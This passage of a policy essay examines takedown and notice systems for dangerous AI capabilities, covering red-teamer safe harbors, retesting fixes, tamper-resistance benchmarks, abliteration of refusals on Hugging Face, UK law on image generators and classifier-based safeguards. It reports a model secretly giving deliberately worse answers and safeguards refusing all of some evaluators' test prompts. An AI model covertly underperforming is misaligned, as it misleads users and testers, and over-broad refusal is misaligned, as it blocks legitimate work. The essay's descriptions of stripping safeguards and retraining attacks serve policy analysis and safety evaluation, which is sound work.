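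The law could instead accept notices only from accredited testers, or only from a government institute. A government has secure laboratories and classified knowledge of weapons that academics lack. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a military laboratory confirms by experiment that a biological design tool is dangerous. But a government may move slowly or want to keep a useful cyber capability for itself. The most sensible arrangement may be one that O'Brien and colleagues mention in passing, where the office takes reports from anyone but reads those from trusted evaluators first. The think tank behind their proposal would give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls (IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*).

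Outside testers also need protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid people from trying to get dangerous output, which testers have to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. They propose that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for doing so. This safe harbor would protect the person who finds the problem, and it would work separately from one for the developer.

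*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the seven large developers it studied offered full protection. Their existing promises covered almost only traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into another person's account. It also reported that OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model behaviour after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, and that Anthropic later began paying for reports of certain serious safeguard failures.

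The evidence that fear of suspension has stopped important research comes mostly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it is hard to say how much research it has stopped. But a notice system can't work if sending a notice means admitting a breach of contract. A developer that wanted legal protection in return for responding to notices could reasonably be required to protect the people who send them.

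### Secrecy and abuse

A good notice about a harmful capability would explain which model gives dangerous help and how to get that help, so publishing the notice could do more harm than ignoring it. Lumen publishes millions of copyright notices with little risk, because readers can at worst use them to find pirated material.

Software security has a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to issue a fix, and then publishes the details. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot of a similar process in which AI laboratories would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want to extend the procedure to AI flaws in general, because the reporting of AI harms is still largely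 improvised. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards still have no safe and reliable way to tell the company.

The procedure fits hosted models fairly well but open-weight models badly, because it assumes that a notice can be published safely once a fix exists. Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights could still use the published notice to elicit the harmful capability, so the details might have to stay secret indefinitely.

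That is one reason to send notices to people other than the developer. In the biological case that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the government asks the tool's developers to restrict access. It also works with companies that make DNA to order to help them recognise dangerous designs, and looks into using the tool to develop vaccines. The screening and vaccine work would help even if nobody could recall any copies of the tool.

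But if a developer and a government office kept capability notices secret, nobody else could measure how many were doubtful. Urban and colleagues could do this for copyright notices only because a public archive had kept them. A partial solution would be to publish each notice's date, developer, general type of harm and outcome, and to let a few outsiders with security clearance audit a sample of the withheld material.

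Rivals would have a strong motive to send false notices. If a notice could force a company to suspend its best model for two weeks, a competitor might time one for launch day. People already send false copyright notices, so somebody would probably try. Copyright law punishes only knowingly false notices, but a law on capabilities could also punish reckless ones. It could also require an independent laboratory to reproduce the reported result before the developer had to take a drastic step such as suspending the model.

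The law shouldn't exclude competitors altogether, because they employ many of the people who are best at testing models, and their motives don't make a finding false. But it should limit what they can learn from the process. O'Brien and colleagues recommend leaving a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, since a competitor or a thief could use them.

### Repeating the test

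Once the developer says it has fixed the problem, a tester should run the original test on both the old version and the new one. If the old version no longer shows the capability, something is wrong with the test. The tester then has to vary the wording, because the developer may have blocked only the questions in the notice. It helps to keep some questions secret from the developer. The tester should also check that the model can still do ordinary work, since a model that refused every question about biology would pass the test.

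Suppose the new version gives no harmful help in 300 trials. If the trials are independent and each has a chance *p* of producing harmful help, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials, the model could therefore still plausibly give harmful help about 1% of the time.

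The true rate might be much lower, say 0.1%. A test of 300 trials would miss a rate that low about three times in four. But somebody who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting the harmful help at least once. The table gives the same calculation for longer tests.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
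|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A program can run 58,000 trials without much trouble if it can also grade them. If a biologist has to spend five minutes reading each answer, the grading takes more than two years of full-time work.

These figures assume that the person making the 1,000 attempts picks questions at random from the same pool as the tester. A determined person would learn from each refusal and try something different, so the real risk could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the developer of a hosted model may notice an account that has asked about the same pathogen 1,000 times, and because one good answer among 999 refusals or bad answers is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A hacker can run attack code to see whether it works, while a novice in biology may not know which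 protocol to trust. That is a reason to demand a lower failure rate for hacking than for biology, although the larger possible death toll from biology is a reason to do the opposite.

### Testing after further training

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so people may not be using the version that passed the test. The tester therefore has to retrain the model as well and measure again. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to do this. It tested 21 open-weight models, altering each with nine methods. Most of the methods retrained the model on harmful examples, two retrained it on harmless material, and one disturbed its internal calculations while it ran.

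After each alteration, they scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that scored highest, as a serious attacker would. They rejected any setting that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam by more than a tenth. Without this limit, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged will agree to any request but may not be able to help much.

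All 21 models, including five that researchers had trained to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 under the method that worked best against each. Hossain and colleagues also report an average across the malicious methods, which gives an idea of how long an attacker would have to search. The worst case is the better measure for certifying a fix to open weights, because only one person needs to find the method that works and post the altered model for everyone else.

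One of their experiments shows the risk of letting developers choose their own test. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, which looks like a near-complete fix. Under the full-strength attack, the score was 0.82 or higher. A developer could honestly report the first result and keep its safe harbor, so the law would have to specify how strong the attack must be.

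TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, but a model can refuse while keeping all the dangerous knowledge. Its scoring also favors answers that sound convincing, whether or not they would work. Most of the models tested were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, though two larger ones were just as easy to alter in a preliminary test.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the knowledge itself. They retrain a model for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is safer than one that gives way after 50, even if both end up in the same place. At each step *t* they calculate

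score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general exams. Multiplying the two prevents a model from scoring well by becoming useless. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of this combined score over the whole run.

The score is a sensible research tool, but a regulator should be wary of it. A model that answers 60% of the hazardous questions and 80% of the ordinary ones correctly scores 0.32, and so does a model that answers 36% and 50%, though the first is clearly more dangerous. The model with the best overall result, Microsoft's small Phi-3, had no special defence against tampering. Each exam had only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, and some models were less than 0.01 apart in the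 final ranking. An attacker can also choose when to stop retraining. For a legal test, it would be more useful to know how much retraining it takes before a model first crosses the danger threshold with its other abilities intact.

### Who could certify the result

The developer knows its model best, but it also has the most to gain from a pass. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report defences surviving thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining. When other teams attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. This gap doesn't imply dishonesty, since people tend to test for attacks they have already thought of, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the developer certify a fix.

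For a hosted model, that person needs the company's permission to look inside. In late 2026, two of the largest developers began giving this permission to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

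These arrangements are too narrow for a certifier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither team's job includes checking whether a reported capability is gone. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

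Even close access doesn't guarantee that the public can check an evaluator's conclusions. METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In a lawsuit over whether a developer had earned its safe harbor, the injured person's lawyers would surely demand to see that kind of evidence.

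Funding is also a problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It has also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. It also says that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. A certificate that protected a developer from lawsuits would shift some of that responsibility, so whoever signs it should be more independent than today's evaluators. A regulator could choose the certifier and charge the developer for the work.

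Testing an open-weight model requires none of this access. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, such as a rival or a graduate student, can repeat a certifier's test and show if a certificate is wrong. Independent checks are therefore easiest for open-weight models, whose released copies the developer can no longer fix.

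## Removing model weights from a host

Most people get open-weight models from a website that stores the weights. The website can delete the file, even though the developer cannot recall copies. The biologist who found the pathogen problem could send her notice to the website instead of the developer.

Removing model weights from a host is the remedy most like an ordinary copyright takedown, because someone other than the host uploaded the file and it has a web address. But an employee of the host still has to decide whether the file should be removed.

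### How Hugging Face handles complaints

Hugging Face is the best-known site of this kind. On November 26, 2026, it had 3,273,389 public model repositories, the folders in which users publish their files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Users can report a repository publicly or privately from a menu on its page, and the company judges the complaint against its content policy. The policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

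Section 230's immunity probably leaves the company little legal reason to enforce that ban, although courts have not settled how the immunity applies to model weights.

Hugging Face moves quickly against files that harm the people who download them. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found an account uploading a fake language model containing a password-stealing program. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). That week another researcher scanned every public repository on the site and found five that carried malware. In the largest of these campaigns, the uploader had attached a Windows program to the end of the weights file, where a scanner can find it without running the model. Users had still downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face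 disabled them.

Complaints about what a model can do are much harder to judge. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Developers train models to refuse requests for things like ransomware, and abliteration undoes that training. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made the model much more likely to answer. Free tools now make the change automatically.

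The 6,500 figure does not measure the number of dangerous models, because uploaders choose the tags themselves, the same model can appear many times in different formats, and a small model that never refuses may still contain no useful information about hacking. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the tools, told Stokel-Walker that the tool only turns a model "into an answering machine".

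Some of the models are capable, though. In September, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version of the model without safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed on the site, and users could download it after accepting some conditions. Other accounts continued to offer models for offensive hacking, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

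One possible explanation is that the removed model's name revealed its purpose. The policy bans models *designed* for attacks, and a name is the easiest evidence of design. An uploader can get around this rule by choosing a less revealing name, which makes the file no less dangerous. Enforcing the ban mainly against models with explicit names would also make risky models harder to find on the site, since fewer uploaders would label them.

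Deleting every abliterated version of GLM-5.3 would leave the hacking knowledge online in the original model. Abliteration only stops a model from refusing requests and adds no knowledge. To remove the capability from its servers, Hugging Face would also have to delete the original, which ordinary programmers use and few people would call a model designed for cyberattacks.

The company could test models instead of reading their names. If a test took one hour on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, running it once on every repository would cost about $6.5 million, not including pay for experts to check the answers. The chipmaker Nvidia, which announced a deal to acquire Hugging Face, could afford that, but a smaller host could not. Testing only the few thousand most capable models would be much cheaper and would probably catch most of the harmful capabilities that matter.

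### A British takedown rule for model files

The United Kingdom has written a notice-and-takedown rule for one harmful capability. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers both a downloadable weights file and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

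The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders retrain ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the results. British law already banned the images but not the retrained models. Investigators at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found an anonymous web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

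Section 72 adds the offence to an older statute, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as section 46A. The rule for hosts is in the new section 46B(6). A host does not commit the offence by storing a file that a user provided if it meets two conditions:

- When the user provided the file, the host did not know that it was, or contained, an image generator of this kind.
- Once the host knew, it promptly removed the file or disabled access to it.

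The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the host's authority or control. A developer that puts its own model on its own website therefore cannot use the exemption.

This rule is shorter than section 512. It prescribes no form for the notice, so an email from the police, a newspaper article or the host's own checks could all give the host knowledge. The host does not have to tell the uploader anything, and the uploader has no counter-notice procedure. The rule does not define "promptly" in hours. Separate exemptions cover companies that only transmit data or keep temporary copies to speed up transmission.

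The rule is also more generous to hosts in one respect, because it refers only to knowledge, whereas section 512 also covers awareness of telltale facts. An ordinary person charged with possessing or supplying a generator needs a different defence and must prove that he neither knew what it was nor had cause to suspect. A host that avoids looking at suspicious uploads might therefore keep its exemption where an individual would have no defence. But a host that knows about the file and leaves it up commits a crime, as does any director or manager who consented to or connived at the offence.

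The British rule avoids two problems that a broader rule would face. The first is the harm done by removing a model by mistake. Almost nobody has a lawful use for a generator of abuse images, so a host can delete a suspected one without worrying much about what its users lose. Deleting a model that can find software flaws would be a greater loss to lawful users, because defenders want it as much as attackers do.

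The other is measurement. The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the file for, and prosecutors do not have to prove how well it works. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for offenders who optimise models for abuse images. A general image model that will produce such pictures for a persistent user is therefore probably outside the offence, even if its output is just as bad. A similar law on pathogens would cover a model that someone had retrained to help with bioweapons, but not the model in the biologist's example, whose developer never intended it to help anyone grow a pathogen.

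Someone may still have to examine a file with an innocent name. An outside tester would have to possess the generator to do this, and might have to create illegal images with it. The Act provides a defence for work done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a separate measure lets the government authorise chosen organisations to hold generators for testing. Useful notices will probably come mostly from the police or those organisations, and a host would have good reason to act on them without testing the file itself.

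None of this has been tested in practice. The Act leaves the starting date to regulations by the Secretary of State, and by late August 2026 the government had not brought into force section 72 or the matching sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland, which contain the same exemption for hosts. It is also unclear how far the law reaches foreign hosts. It applies to what British nationals and companies do abroad, but Hugging Face is an American company, and a prosecutor might have to show that it supplied the file within the United Kingdom.

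The Act's offence on nudification tools has been in force since June 29, 2026. Section 99 makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in creating fake intimate images of a person. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence. A thing counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. A court could presumably consider how an uploader named and advertised a model, as well as what the model does.

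Section 99 also has a hosting exemption, worded almost the same as the one in section 72. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the British offence pressures hosts to remove the tools themselves.

Parliament gave notice-and-takedown protection to companies that store other people's models, but it expected more of developers. A person charged under section 99 has a defence if he can prove that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool on somebody without that person's consent. Withdrawing the tool after a complaint might count as one such step, but a developer that did no testing and added no safeguards would struggle to use this defence, however fast it reacted later.

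It is too early to know whether hosts are complying. In June, just before the offence took effect, the publication that ran Stokel-Walker's article reported that Hugging Face was hosting nudification tools aimed at senior American political figures. Such a report could itself give a host the knowledge that starts its duty to remove the tools. The Home Office did not publish its police guidance on the offence, including the exemption for hosts, until October 15 (*Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, 2026).

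### Copies that outlast the removal

Even a host that obeys every notice can delete only its own copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files online as a torrent. People download a torrent in pieces from one another, so there is no central host to receive a notice. In March Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the script the next day, and people went on sharing the torrent. By then programmers were already running the smaller versions on laptops.

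In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and soon put them back online from their own accounts.

Microsoft could not easily have used copyright law to have copies of the model taken down, because it had released some versions under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the work and cannot be revoked. Many developers of open-weight models use similar licences. To have copies of such a model taken down, a developer would need a law that bans the file for some other reason, as the British offences do.

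Neither model had a proven harmful capability, so these cases are evidence of how fast weights spread, not of what the copies did. Weights spread fast because they are easy to copy. A 140-gigabyte file takes about three hours to download over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection. Some people also run mirrors, or duplicate download sites, to keep models available after a removal. Models can also remain available by accident. When Faisal's article appeared, one of the malware-carrying models that Hugging Face had disabled was still available from another host.

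What a removal can prevent is new downloads, and how many it prevents depends on how soon it comes. Suppose interest in a model is highest on the day of its release and halves every *h* days. If the host removes it after *t* days, the share of all downloads still to come is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Some of the people who would have downloaded it later will find another copy. If that share is *q*, the removal prevents

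(1 − *q*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

of the downloads that would otherwise have happened. The table uses a halving time of ten days, which is only an illustration.

| Days from release to removal | Downloads prevented if nobody finds another copy | Downloads prevented if half of later users do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 47% |
| 7 | 62% | 31% |
| 30 | 13% | 6% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the biologist's case, she makes her discovery a month after the release. Even an instant removal would then prevent only about an eighth of the downloads, and proving that the model gives real help would add further delay. A late removal would prevent a larger share of downloads if people kept downloading the model steadily for a year, and a smaller share for models like WizardLM-2, which many people download on the first day.

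The main technical difference between removing model weights and removing a film is how the harm depends on the number of copies. A studio whose film spreads to 10,000 people loses some sales, and each further download it prevents reduces the loss a little. If model weights can help someone make a pathogen, one copy in the wrong hands may be enough, so preventing half the downloads does not necessarily prevent half the harm.

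### Making access harder

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available models without safeguards are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but hosting a model with the safeguards already removed makes it available to people who wouldn't do that work. Removing the model therefore does some good if it makes careless attackers give up, even if it delays careful ones by only an afternoon.

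The benefit of removing weights from a host depends on who the attackers are. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may be acting on impulse and may not know how to install a model from an obscure site, but a criminal gang that expects to make millions from ransomware will find a copy. Even casual users may persist, as many users of pirate and deepfake sites seem to have done. AI assistants can also help unskilled people install software, so a few extra technical steps are less of an obstacle than they used to be.

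Delaying a model's spread can be valuable in itself when defenders can use the time. The attacks in Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws, which people can protect themselves against by updating their browsers. Slowing the spread of such a model by a few weeks would give more people time to update. Delay helps less against fake nudes because potential victims can't protect themselves by installing an update.

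In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. He begins with a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. No one could have switched off LLaMA in this way once its weights were available by torrent.

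Sending notices to download sites has limited effect because a user needs the site only once. For the largest models, notices to companies that provide computing power may work better. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, and running it at a useful speed requires a server that few individuals own. Most people would need a company to run the model for them or rent them the machines every time they used it, so a notice to that company could cut off even people who already have the file.

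Takedown notices would work best against companies that advertise a particular model and run it for their customers. A company that only rents out machines usually doesn't know which weights a customer has loaded, and it would have to inspect private files to find out. Notices to hosts also don't stop people from running smaller models on their own computers, as they did with LLaMA on laptops within weeks of its release, and engineers keep finding ways to fit more ability into fewer weights.

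## Patching or withdrawing a model that its developer still runs

If the biologist's notice concerns a model that runs only on its developer's servers, it goes to a company that can change the model for every user at once. The company may also have records of who has been asking about pathogens. A site that stores downloadable weights can't change the copies users already have, and it has no records of what they ask the model.

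The company could suspend a suspicious user's account, go back to an older version of the model, or switch the model off. It could add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those on a forbidden subject. It could also train the model to refuse requests on that subject, or limit the subject to users who have verified their identity. Developers rarely publish how long these steps take, so most of the times in the table are estimates.

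| Remedy | Likely time | What it stops | Lawful use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes | One user, until he opens another account | All of that user's work, if the suspicion was wrong |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All use of that model | Everything the model was good for |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Whatever the earlier version could not do | The newer version's improvements |
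| Add a classifier | Hours to make an existing one stricter, days or weeks to train a new one | Requests and answers like those it learned to recognise | Harmless requests that look similar |
| Retrain refusals | A week or more | Requests that the model recognises as harmful | Harmless questions on the same subject |
| Restrict to verified users | Minutes if the checks already exist, probably months if not | Anonymous users and those without credentials | Work by people who cannot or will not be verified |

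The quick remedies that apply to the whole model are also the crudest. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update had made it flatter users, and the switch took about a day. Restoring an older version would help with the pathogen only if that version lacked the capability, and it may have weaker safeguards. Suspending an account doesn't affect other users, but it leaves the capability available to anyone else who asks.

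### An early test of takedown methods

Wei, Shi and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether developers can take content down from a language model in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). Their benchmark, CoTaEval, starts with a list of news articles and book passages that a model should stop reproducing, as if the copyright owners had complained. In one experiment, they trained a small Llama 2 model on the listed news articles, gave it the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the original. In another, they put the listed text in the models' prompts, as a search tool would.

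They compared eight methods. The simplest is a standing instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text. Another adds random noise to the model's choice of each next word. A filter called MemFree checks whether the next word would complete a phrase on the list, and if so takes the model's next choice instead. R-CAD runs the model a second time with the listed text in view, then scores each possible word as

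(1 + *α*)*a* − *αb*

where *a* is the word's ordinary score, *b* is its score with the listed text in view, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Words that the listed text makes likely therefore become less likely. The other four methods were forms of unlearning.

Wei and colleagues measured similarity in eight ways, from exact copying to closeness of meaning, and combined the results into a win rate, the chance that a method beats another method picked at random on a given example and measure. They also tested whether the model kept its general knowledge and could still answer questions about facts in the listed articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts. They also measured how much each method slowed the model down. The table gives results for the model that had memorised the news articles.

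| Method | Win rate at reducing similarity | General knowledge exam | Facts from listed articles (out of 100) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.3% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| Standing instruction | 54.1% | 34.0% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 14.7% | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3% | 40.5, or 5.7 when triggered | 0.53 |
| Unlearning with the highest win rate | 66.2% | 33.1% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

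No method did well on everything. R-CAD nearly halved the model's speed. The unlearning method in the table also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 4.7 to 2.4, and its speed figure leaves out the work of finding good settings in advance. MemFree did little damage, but it often failed when the model misspelled a word or added a space, so nearly the whole passage still came out.

These results apply only partly to harmful capabilities. A good copyright takedown removes the wording and keeps the facts, but a notice about a pathogen is meant to remove the facts, however they are worded. A filter that misses a misspelling is unlikely to catch a full paraphrase. The unlearning methods also removed facts from the listed articles, which would matter less if those facts were dangerous, but they damaged the model's knowledge of other news articles about as badly. Wei and colleagues used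 models from 2023 and did not test trained classifiers, which developers now rely on heavily.

### What classifiers block

A classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless text, so it can recognise a subject in wording it has never seen. In 2025 Anthropic tested an early set, called Constitutional Classifiers, against 10,000 computer-written attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and running the model took about 24% more computing power. Wybitul (2025) writes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that these classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries.

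That is a low rate, but harmful requests are probably much rarer. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. For every million requests, it will flag about 5,000 harmless ones and nine or ten harmful ones, so only about one flag in 500 will be right. A developer that suspended an account after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people. Repeated flags are much better evidence, especially if someone reads the conversations before the account is suspended.

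An average rate of mistaken refusals can also hide a heavy burden on a few users. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries to one company's models concern pathogens. If all the mistaken refusals fell on those queries, more than half of the queries would be refused. Real mistakes are more spread out, but people who work on pathogens, such as virologists, will still see far more of them than users such as novelists.

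Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. According to Tech Jack Solutions, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. The figure includes correct blocks and is measured per session rather than per request, so it is not an error rate.

The safeguards interfered far more with some kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, this happened with 100% of the prompts. Anthropic describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad". They check files and search results as well as what the user types, so a document that the user has never read can trigger a block.

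At first, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI, without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Copyright law requires a host to tell the uploader about a removal, and there is a good case for similarly requiring AI developers to tell users when a safeguard affects an answer. A user who doesn't know about a block can't object to it, and a tester may mistake a hidden block for a missing capability.

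### A gap that took a week to repair

The best-documented repair of a reported gap is in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received early access on October 26, 2026. In one test, it asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the evaluators delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated model refused every request in the test, even without the classifiers.

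A week is quick, but the circumstances were favourable. OpenAI had invited the testers and given them special access, so they did not have to persuade a stranger at the company that the problem was real, and the public could not yet use the model. The gap was also in a second layer of protection, since every version with the full safeguards had refused the whole test.

Trained refusals still matter as a second layer, because people may get past a classifier, and a developer may switch it off for customers it trusts. Refusals can fail too, but an attacker facing both layers has to defeat both. The disadvantage is that the model may also refuse trusted customers, unless the developer gives them a different version.

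### Who is asking

Wybitul gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question that neither a classifier nor a trained refusal can judge well. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. A system that receives only the text of the question has to refuse both people or help both, and either of them can claim to work on vaccines. Someone planning harm can also split a project into questions that don't look dangerous on their own.

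Wybitul proposes checking the user's credentials as well as the text. Experts would sort a field's knowledge into categories by risk, and users would have to prove more about themselves to reach the riskier ones. In biology, basic knowledge would stay open. Gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, which costs under $2 per user, and the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When an answer fell into a restricted category, the system would look up the user's credentials before releasing it.

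Verification looks like a clear improvement for requests that the model now refuses, because legitimate users can get verified instead of being turned away. It is harder to justify for requests that the model now answers, since some people would have to prove their identity to get something they already have. Wybitul argues that this burden is justified in pathogen biology. Even a clumsy system that demanded verification for every pathogen question would affect only the 0.85% of queries that fall in that field.

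The title of Wybitul's paper overstates what its argument supports. Wybitul proposes a design but reports no experiment, and the system would still need a classifier to put each answer in the right category. A credential also identifies a person without showing what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would presumably have passed any such check. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate could lose access, and the developer would hold a list linking real names to sensitive questions, as Wybitul acknowledges. Still, verification would shut out most people with no professional reason to ask, and it would leave a record that investigators could follow.

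Developers already do something similar for hacking. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model refuses more readily when the company has flagged a user as high risk.

### Nineteen days offline

The US Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, is probably the closest thing so far to a takedown notice for a hosted model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, alongside Mythos 5, a more powerful and more tightly controlled model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack.

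The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. According to Khawam, the company could not check nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. If it had already been checking identities, it might have cut off only the people the order covered.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic says the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration the company reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But even if the government was right about the danger, its order would be a poor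 model for a notice because it gave the developer no test to repeat or standard to meet.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. This seems right if every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, as Anthropic says. If a safe harbor required withdrawal each time someone found such a gap, every developer would soon have to either withdraw its product or lose the safe harbor's protection.

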